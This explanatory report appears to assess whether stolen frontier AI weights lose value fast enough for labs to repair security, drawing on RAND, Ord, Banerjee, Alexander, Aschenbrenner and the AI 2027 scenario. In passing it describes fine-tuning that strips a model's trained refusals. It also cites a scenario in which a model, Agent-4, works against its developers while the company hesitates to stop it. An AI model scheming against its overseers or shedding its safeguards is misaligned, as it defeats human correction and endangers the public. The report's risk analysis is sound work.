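# Do stolen AI model weights lose their value quickly enough to give labs a second chance?

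## What is lost when a model's weights are stolen

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. In the models behind chatbots and coding agents, each weight sets how strongly one small processing unit acts on another. During training, the model works through an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone who has the full set of weights can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given date, released or not) keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access instead. People who work on AI security expect thieves to try to steal these weights, but they disagree about how long a theft would matter, since a stolen copy stops improving while the company that built it moves on to better models.

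### Why a copy is enough

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this size helps defenders somewhat, because large files are easier to monitor and contain than small ones.

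RAND concentrates on weights mainly because a model costs far more to make than to run. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Those sums exclude much of the spending on data, algorithms and staff. Running a finished model (inference) cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate. A token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words. At that price, the GPT-4 training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are old, and newer models work through long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a thief would have to spend heavily on chips to run thousands of copies at once, though not to run a single copy.

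A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND thought this harder to protect than the weights. Many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and an attacker may be able to work it out from the structure of the stolen file.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model. That seems right for using the model but too strong for building the next one, because the weights don't include the training data, the training code, or what the team learned from failed runs.

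### Why the developer's controls do not bind a thief

A company that hosts its own model can control how people use it by monitoring traffic for signs of misuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing accounts. These controls are separate software on the company's servers, so someone running a copy elsewhere doesn't install them.

The company trains refusals into the weights, however, so a stolen copy includes them. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a chosen set of examples, can quickly remove them. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, reviews this evidence and concludes that stolen weights would pose similar risks to open ones, potentially with none of the mitigations.

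A model meant to stay secret may be more dangerous in strangers' hands than one built for open release, because its developer has less reason to prepare it for tampering. To prepare for an open release, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that even these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which, by a figure Bengio and colleagues cite, works ten times better against harmful fine-tuning than defences added afterwards.

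A lab also loses the power to withdraw or repair the stolen copy of its model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small set of testers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable enough at hacking to be dangerous. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and went on using the model regularly. Despite this bad failure of access control, Anthropic still controlled the service, so it could look for the way in and close it. If the forum members had held the weights, they could have run the model without the service, and closing the way in would not have stopped them.

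### Why nobody can undo it

A thief who steals a model's weights takes a copy, so the lab still has the original. The lab can go on selling access to its model, but it is no longer the only one able to run it. Arresting the thief and seizing the thief's computers do not restore that exclusivity, because nobody can show that there isn't another copy somewhere else.

Bengio and colleagues make the same observation about deliberate releases. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and pass it on. Theft may differ from release in how far the copies spread. A state intelligence service would presumably keep a stolen frontier model to itself, while a criminal group might sell it to several buyers. Whether a model is released or stolen, the number of holders can grow, and the lab cannot reduce it on its own. Researchers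 are developing ways to tell whether one model descends from another, which could help a lab recognise its own work in a competitor's product but would not recover the stolen model.

### What counts as theft

News reports also call several other things "theft", and the differences affect how long the loss lasts. The most common confusion is with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A distiller gets an imitation rather than the original weights, pays for its own training, and depends on access that the developer can try to cut off.

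The OECD's incident database, whose summaries are AI-generated, shows how easily weight theft can be confused with other incidents. Two entries have "stealing" or "theft" in their titles, but neither describes anyone copying Claude's weights. *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) is about alleged distillation. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers a distillation complaint and a packaging error through which Anthropic itself published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool.

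An open release gives up the weights as irrevocably as a theft would, but everybody gets them at once, so no recipient gains an edge over the rest. Accidental leaks come closest to theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with selected researchers when the weights turned up online, so nobody had to break into Meta to get them.

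### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. A year later, the finding still appears to hold for frontier models, but it has become less clear-cut for AI models in general.

The strongest challenge to that claim is the case of Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, 2026, and investigators traced it to a well-known criminal group that works for money. In the second, later that month, attackers came in through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines. For a limited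 set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, listed unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed and said they aimed to steal access tokens, the digital keys to AI services, for resale. So criminals reached some weights, apparently while looking for something else, but the models were customers' unfinished work, which is very different from a foreign state obtaining a finished frontier model.

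Two other incidents are marginal cases. The OECD entry *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a group named TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. The entry mentions no weights, and Mistral said its core systems were unaffected. The older incident involves NovelAI, a service that generates images and text. A user thread on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a November 2022 copyright complaint, in the name of NovelAI's owner, about the distribution of leaked checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights. If the complaint is genuine, a commercial model's weights were already circulating without permission in 2022. The thread is poor evidence, though, and one participant denied that the owner had sent the accused uploader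 any such notice.

Nobody has been able to track what a thief did with a stolen frontier model or when the thief stopped using it. Every claim about how fast such a model loses its value therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as how quickly free models catch up with secret ones or what companies gain from using their own models in research.

The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, spies have reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers a theft may not want to tell its customers. The Russian operators behind the SolarWinds compromise, which reached several American government departments, went undetected for about 14 months.

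For lack of cases, people in the field tend to describe the danger by who could succeed. The usual vocabulary comes from RAND, which sorts attackers into five tiers: amateurs, professional hackers after easy targets, criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, the ordinary operations of leading state-level hacking organisations, and the top-priority operations of the most capable of them. Five security levels match the tiers, so a lab at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 can probably stop syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 can probably stop a leading state that has made the theft a priority. The scale is organised expert judgement, not a measurement, and rests on interviews with 32 specialists and workshops where they debated the estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to stopping syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), that others have made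 no public commitment, and that AI data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers. Some of the remedies would take years to put in place.

### Two ways to value a stolen model

Suppose a thief steals a model that can solve 70 out of 100 difficult programming problems, when the best model the thief could otherwise use solves 50. A year later, the thief could download one that solves 75. The stolen model has lost its 20-problem advantage and, with it, its competitive value, which is what it is worth because it beats the available alternatives. Its absolute capability, meaning what it can do regardless of other models, has not changed.

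Whether that is reassuring depends on what the 70 problems are. If they are all routine business software tasks, the thief now owns an outdated product. But if one of them is breaking into a water utility's control system, the existence of better models alone does little to help the utility's engineers.

The competitive value of stolen weights also depends on which other models the thief can use. A criminal gang would compare the stolen model with those it can download or rent, while a rival lab would compare it with its own best model. The same weights could therefore be worth a great deal to the gang and very little to the lab.

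People who disagree about weight theft often have different kinds of value in mind. They disagree about whether stolen weights lose their value quickly enough for a lab to discover the theft and repair its security before it builds a model whose theft would be catastrophic. According to the second-chance argument, they do, because the lab's next models soon surpass the stolen one. Another answer is that this argument fails near the point where AI can do most of the work of AI research, since a thief who takes a model then may never fall behind again. A third is that a thief can use the stolen model to speed up its own development, and so keep part of the gain after the model is out of date.

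## The case that a stolen model is a time-limited loss

The argument that labs get a second chance after a theft begins with the pace of the industry, in which developers now replace their best models within months. That pace alone does not make the loss temporary.

### What the argument has to assume

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The frontier soon passes the stolen model, so the thief's advantage lasts for months and not for years.
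2. The stolen model falls short of decisive danger, meaning that nobody can use it to do something beyond repair, such as killing millions of people or gaining a permanent military lead.
3. The lab learns of the theft and repairs its security before it has a model that would be decisively dangerous in a thief's hands.
4. The theft does not itself bring that danger closer, for instance by helping the thief build such a model sooner.

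If all four hold, a lab whose weights are stolen today suffers a temporary loss and gets a second chance to protect the models that matter most.

The conclusion depends on all of them. If progress stalled, the thief would share the lead for years. If the stolen model could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, a single use in the first month would be enough to cause a disaster, and a better model in the sixth month would do little to help. If the lab never noticed the theft, the thief could steal the next model the same way. And if the stolen model helped the thief build its own dangerous system, even perfect security at the lab would come too late, because the thief would not need to steal again.

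The premise about repair depends on timing. Let $n$ be the months until the lab notices the theft, $r$ the months it then needs for repairs, and $T$ the months until it has a model whose theft would be decisive. The lab gets its second chance only if $n + r < T$. If such a model is 18 months away and repairs take six, the lab has a year to notice the theft. It would discover an intrusion that stayed hidden for 14 months, as the SolarWinds one did, too late.

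The premises are also in tension. Fast AI progress makes a stolen copy lose value sooner, but it also shortens $T$, which leaves labs less time for repairs unless AI speeds up security work by as much. Fast progress also doesn't obviously make spies easier to notice.

The four premises are this report's reconstruction of the argument. The writers who best support them each defend only part of it, and none concludes that a stolen model is a time-limited loss.

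### Ord on what a thief saves

The most precise argument for expecting stolen weights to lose value comes from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. When he wrote it, labs had reportedly found that models much larger than GPT-4 were only modestly better. They were getting better results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answered. Ord asked what would follow if training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, stayed at about the GPT-4 level while the compute for running models grew a hundredfold.

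In that case a thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and better algorithms and cheaper chips were cutting that cost about fourfold a year. If training cost $100 million at the time of the theft, a competitor could train an equivalent model for $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after. The thief would also still have to pay for inference, which at the scale of the leading companies would cost much more than the training.

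How much larger depends on how many questions the thief asks, which one can work out from an appendix to the essay. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes compute roughly proportional to $N \times D$. Answering $d$ questions with $I$ tokens each takes roughly $d \times N \times I$. The thief avoids the first cost and pays the second, so the ratio of what the thief pays to what the thief saves is about

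$$\frac{dI}{D}.$$

For a GPT-4-level model, Ord puts $D$ at about 10 trillion tokens and $I$ at about 1,000. On those figures, answering 10 billion questions uses as much compute as training the model did, as does answering 100 million if each answer takes a hundred times more reasoning. This leaves out constant factors and the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A company with hundreds of millions of customers reaches those numbers quickly. But a thief who asks a million of the longer questions uses only 1% of the compute that training took, and so still saves nearly all of it by stealing the model.

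The argument therefore applies to a thief who wants to run a business, but hardly at all to one who wants a few valuable answers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the revised version of the essay published in October, concedes this. It moves the plateau up to the GPT-5 level, drops the fourfold figure from the passage, and claims only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. Ord adds that some misuse might become easier. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on a handful of tasks, and more models can reach that level if their users can run them with extra reasoning.

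Both versions also describe a future in which a stolen file would hold its value much better. Labs can use long, expensive reasoning during training to produce examples, then train the next model on them to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned this way. It played against itself with the help of a search through possible moves, trained its network to predict what the search would find, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network could play at about the level of a human professional without any search. Anyone who stole it would have had a professional-strength player without paying for the search used in training.

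Ord therefore conditionally supports part of the premise that stolen weights lose value over time. He doesn't claim that labs will notice thefts or that current models are harmless.

### Training has not plateaued

The condition looked reasonable in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but expected the company to return to larger training runs.

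In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexity of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models have been through only pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token that actually comes next in text outside its training data, so a lower figure means better prediction. In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

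The slow stretch supports Ord's argument for the period in which he was writing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and from later rounds of training. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) attributes the change to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solving the problem around March 2026, and then applying two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's curve is falling too.

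Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but the test set is small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to settle the matter but would still like to see the same plot against training compute, which is reasonable because prediction can also improve through better data or algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The cause of an improvement hardly matters to a thief, because the stolen weights include the improvement whatever produced it.

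Now that training is advancing again, a particular stolen copy still loses value because the cost of matching it keeps falling, but stealing weights becomes more valuable because each new model is worth more than the last. In Ord's scenario, these two values moved together. The falling value of the stolen copy helps a lab that has just lost a model, provided the thief can't steal again.

The other half of the condition, that running models would take most of the new compute, hasn't clearly held either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years and that in 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between research and serving customers. The thief's inference bill can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, estimates that the cost of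 reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million for the same score, and the cost had fallen about threefold.

Falling inference costs only partly help a thief. Cheaper chips and better serving software make an old stolen model cheaper to run, but much of the saving comes from newer models that are smaller or reason more concisely, and those compete with the stolen one. On balance, this weakens Ord's point that inference costs would burden the thief and strengthens the simpler point that the stolen model becomes obsolete.

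Counting only the training run also understates what a lab loses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about $500 million going to the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and synthetic data. A thief gets a model that benefited from all of that spending, but doesn't learn which experiments worked.

### Banerjee's reasons for a small gain

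In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee gives that missing knowledge as one reason to think a thief may gain little. His post is a list of threats that he says he wrote hastily, and it doesn't try to show that theft is harmless.

Banerjee first argues that a thief would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the developer has far more chips and spreads its costs over many more customers. He doubts that even a state such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices. A thief might attract customers if the stolen model were unreleased and better value than anything on sale, but he assumes the developer would then release its own best model and win them back. This seems right about commercial sales, but it doesn't apply to a buyer or a government that wants the model for its own use.

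Banerjee thinks the weights would teach a rival's researchers the model's architecture and not much else. A reply in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests that a thief who opened the file would see a list of the blocks of numbers, their sizes and probably useful names for them. The list would not include the training data, which seem to matter more than design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public datasets and yearly public designs from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiments were tiny by frontier standards and used only public methods, so the ratio may differ inside a leading lab. Still, the results support Banerjee's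 view that a thief with only the weights would not know how to make the next model.

He acknowledges two ways around this. If a company trained a model on its internal documents, the thief could ask the model about the company's methods. An intruder who got far enough to copy the weights has also probably taken many of those methods already. The second possibility seems more serious, because it means thieves may rarely steal the weights alone.

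Banerjee's remaining reason is that free alternatives are close behind. Another state might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but he doubts it would be worth that much if an open-weight model were only a couple of months behind. The gap may be wider, at least in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Even with a gap that long, a buyer who can wait for the free model has a reason to offer less.

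In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after the release of GPT-4.5, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage responded to people who think weights aren't worth guarding because others can imitate models cheaply. He agreed that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. But he argued that some weights would always be worth protecting very well, for example because they cost billions of dollars or because a developer trained them on sensitive data.

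Banerjee would probably agree, since he makes an exception for unreleased models. If a lab were using a model internally that made its research five times faster, a thief could use the copy to speed up its own research just as much, and a country that was behind could leap ahead. He also makes an exception for misuse by people who remove the model's safeguards. His reasons for expecting a thief to gain little therefore apply mainly when the model has already been released and the thief wants profit or technical secrets.

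### Alexander on stronger models offsetting weaker ones

Another reason for reassurance is that others may have better models than the thief's copy. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, explained why he was neutral about whether governments should ban open-weight models, even though he worries about AI takeover and nobody can control such a model after its release. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects them to stay ahead. If the closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their developers intended, they would have those six months to warn people about a dangerous open model and prepare for it. He thinks the balance would still favour the defenders after that.

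Alexander writes about deliberate releases and doesn't discuss theft. His reasoning applies best to a stolen copy that is already old. Suppose a criminal gang has a year-old stolen model that is good at finding flaws in software. The lab and its customers have better models, and can use them to find and fix the same flaws. In this respect, the gang's copy is like an open-weight model with few users.

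Open-weight models reach a given level of ability six months after closed models, which gives defenders time to learn what models at that level can do. The theft of a lab's newest model removes that delay, because the thief has the model as soon as the lab does, and perhaps before any customer. The stolen copy will eventually be six months behind, but the most dangerous period comes before then.

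Secrecy makes this worse. When a company releases a model openly, outside researchers can test it and warn about what they find. After an undetected theft, they may not even know that a model with such abilities exists, and the lab doesn't know that an adversary has it. The thief is also likely to be less careful than a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people who steal weights face none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to deploy their models safely.

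Alexander also assumes that people who hold an open model can use it but can't improve on it, because they lack a frontier lab's computing power. That is true of hobbyists but may be false of a government with its own AI companies, the thief that security specialists fear most. And his conclusion depends on somebody having aligned the stronger models, which he says nobody currently knows how to do.

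### Whether the first theft gives warning

Alexander limits his reassurance to takeover by AI. Human misuse troubles him more, but he tolerates the risk for a reason similar to the second-chance argument. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once a small one has happened. He predicts that criminals with open models will do some billions of dollars of damage, and then everyone will panic and ban the models. Biological attacks frighten him more, but he expects AI to make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first such attack would kill few people and still provoke a response.

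If the same pattern held for theft, the first stolen frontier model would do limited harm and shock labs into protecting the next. But labs can only react to a theft they notice, and while terrorist attacks are public, a spy who has copied a file has every reason to keep quiet and come back. Alexander refuses to rely on early warnings from a superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would show nothing until it was ready. He also concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that none might occur between the time the danger is mild and the time it is extreme. The same could be true of theft. No theft of a frontier model has yet been confirmed, and the first to come to light may involve a model that is already too dangerous to lose.

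Even a lab that notices a theft may not manage to fix its security. Banerjee says labs might tighten security so much after a theft that attackers would get only one chance, but he wouldn't be surprised if attackers got many, because security is hard. Brundage gives an economic reason for the same doubt, which is that a company whose competitors are only months behind can't accept a security measure that halves the speed of its research. The close competition that makes a stolen model outdated quickly therefore also makes it harder for the lab to secure its next one.

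It is uncertain how much time labs have, but their own scientists don't act as if they have plenty. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, despite what competitors could learn from them, because he thinks shared safety measures are urgent. Kaplan replied that, given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, where AI systems build their own successors. If a model capable of that is only a generation or two away, $T$ may already be shorter than the time it takes to discover a careful spy.

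## The case that theft near a critical threshold would be decisive

A stolen model that could do AI research might not go out of date as other models do, because whoever held it could use it to develop its successor. The people most worried about such a theft largely accept that stealing an ordinary model gives only a temporary advantage, but they doubt that a lab can rely on this once its models do most of the research that produces new models.

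### The research-automation threshold

The research-automation threshold is the point at which a model can do most of the work of AI research and so greatly speed up the development of its successors. It comes before full recursive self-improvement, which needs no human intervention. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a growing delegation of research to AI that could in principle end in full recursive self-improvement, though it gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

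After a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two tests in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. A lab meets the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This test is closer to the research-automation threshold than the second.

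AI agents meet the second test, which concerns danger, if within about a year they could improve themselves or other systems enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do so with little computing power and the help of a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues think AI agents may never meet this test. They count as "little" anything below a hundred times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, so a model could meet the test and still need far more chips than a criminal gang could find.

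### How a thief could keep up

Suppose the lab's best model improves by $a$ points a month on some scale of ability. After $t$ months the lab is $at$ points ahead of the stolen copy. Now suppose the copy is good enough at research for the thief to run thousands of instances of it, have them write code and test ideas, train a better model on the results, and use that model for the next round. If this moves the thief forward by $b$ points a month, the lab's lead after $t$ months is only

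$$(a-b)\,t.$$

The thief has now built better models than the one it stole. If the thief improves its models as fast as the lab does ($b = a$), the lab never pulls ahead. If the thief improves them half as fast ($b = a/2$), the lab pulls ahead half as fast as it would from a thief who only used the stolen file. Both speeds would rise over time, because each better model would speed up further improvement.

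A stolen model that can do research could rediscover much of the knowledge needed to make the next model, which the weights alone don't reveal. This weakens one of the reasons for expecting a thief to gain little. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves with such a model could build more powerful systems without first assembling a skilled workforce.

In Banerjee's example, the lab hasn't released the model that makes research five times faster. This matters because a rival could rent a released model, though the lab might restrict its use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic has countermeasures to stop rivals from using Fable 5 for research that could help train frontier models. These countermeasures wouldn't affect a thief, but to get the full fivefold gain, the thief would need enough chips to run the copies and test the ideas they produce.

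### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. China could then start its own explosion at once, he wrote, even if it had been far behind. The American lead would vanish, and both countries would race to superintelligence with no time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while one or two months would leave none.

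Aschenbrenner agreed with the optimists about the models that existed in 2024. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it wouldn't help China much, and he was more worried about spies taking the methods. But he didn't think labs could wait for a theft before responding. He argued that protection against the best state hackers would take years to build, so a lab that started too late would have to choose between continuing development, which would give China superintelligence, and stopping to fix its security, in which case it might lose its lead.

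His claim that the lead would vanish depends on the thief's computing power. He thought China might be able to build much larger data centres than America. If America could build the larger ones instead, the outcome would be very different.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a theft month by month, in a scenario about two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It uses a research multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up their progress in algorithms. At a multiplier of 3, a week of work with AI yields as much of this progress as three weeks without it. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growing computing power.

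In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's hackers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders therefore debate whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. They wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept for its own research. With an insider's credentials, the thieves get into about 25 servers, copy about 4% of the model from each, and finish in under two hours.

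| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for research |
| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain is training Agent-2 |
| February 2027 | 3 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 automates coding |
| June 2027 | 10 | AI does most of the research |
| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent, at 10, is two months behind |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 surpasses human researchers |

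The theft helps DeepCent but doesn't let it catch up with OpenBrain. By August DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink. Measured in months of research at the old human pace, OpenBrain's lead is also larger after the theft than before. The six-month lead before the theft, at a multiplier of 1.5, equalled about nine months of research. The two-month lead afterward equals somewhere between 20 and 50, because OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 over those months.

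The theft does its damage by making OpenBrain less willing to stop using Agent-4. In September the company's safety team finds signs that the model is working against its developers and asks the company to stop using it. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario supports Aschenbrenner's fear about losing the margin for safety much better than his prediction that the lead would vanish.

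*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it can't show that a real theft would go this way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and by its own account its uncertainty rises substantially for events after 2026. In a review of its forecasts in the second half of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, judged that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace and that China was about seven months behind, close to the scenario's six. But the Chinese government doesn't appear to have merged its AI companies yet into a single project like the one that steals the weights in the scenario.

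The review also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's security weaker than the scenario had assumed. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL3, enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, before the theft. The reviewers doubted that the real companies had reached SL3, since they couldn't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents, though the weights alone might be better protected.

### Security that comes too late

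OpenBrain improves its security after the theft. Its monitoring detects the transfer the morning it happens, and the White House sends military and intelligence staff to help. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) allows a month for the American government to learn of the theft and expects OpenBrain to move up to SL4. Reaching SL5 takes about 12 months, even when it is a top government priority.

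That would be early 2028, but in the scenario superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The partial repair still stops China from stealing more weights, so it has to train its own models from then on, although a remaining spy passes on research secrets until August. OpenBrain gets its second chance to protect its models, but by then DeepCent is already using Agent-2 to build better models.

Some AI safety researchers describe a simplified scenario in which a lab builds a model that makes its research ten times faster, mainly for commercial reasons and with weak security. China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the lab, so every later model is safe. But China's research has sped up as well, so the lab feels it must race on to systems far more intelligent than people. If the government had secured the lab before the theft, America would have had a longer lead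 and more to bargain with, and could have slowed down at the most dangerous stage.

The second-chance argument fails here even though the lab notices the theft and fixes the weakness. Its fourth premise, that the theft does not bring the danger closer, is false.

One reply is that secrecy can cause a race. If two governments can't see each other's models, each may assume the worst and speed up, as rivals do when they can't count each other's warheads. A country that had stolen a copy would at least know what it faced, and a lab that expected rivals to copy its work at once would gain less by rushing. The comparison with warheads is weak, though, because counting warheads doesn't give the inspector any, while stealing a research model gives the thief the capability and a means of extending it. Letting inspectors have limited access to a rival's models might provide some of the same reassurance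 without handing over the capability, if anyone could verify that the inspectors were seeing the best models.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Whether this is a distant worry depends on how much current models help to build their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. As late as May, they had worked fewer hours in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. OpenAI concluded that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

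These figures measure activity, and OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with them because other steps in research become bottlenecks. It gave no figure for the overall speed-up. Researchers ran more experiments per person than before, but they also had far more computing power. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

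Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Staff it surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview estimated, on average, that the model made them four times as productive. An earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, according to a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

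The post under discussion, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, disputes the fourfold figure. It asks how much faster Anthropic's staff would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it, and guesses about 1.55 times. If $L$ is that factor and computing power for experiments stays the same, the post's rough model puts the overall speed of AI progress at

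$$\frac{2}{3}L^{0.55}+\frac{1}{3}.$$

In this model, two thirds of progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, and faster staff speed up only the research. Staff who worked four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. With Redwood's own guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up for staff, the formula gives about 1.2. That is close to the 15–20% speed-up that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in February 2026, though he was talking about earlier models and may have meant a different quantity. Redwood Research considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the effect of a fourfold staff speed-up between 1.3 and 2.1.

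When Anthropic released the Mythos survey, it estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood's model suggests that staff would only need to work 5.3 times faster. Later in 2026, Anthropic still rated Claude Fable 5.1 well below its human researchers and judged that the model's effect on research fit the existing trend. But in early November, in a filing for its stock market listing, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

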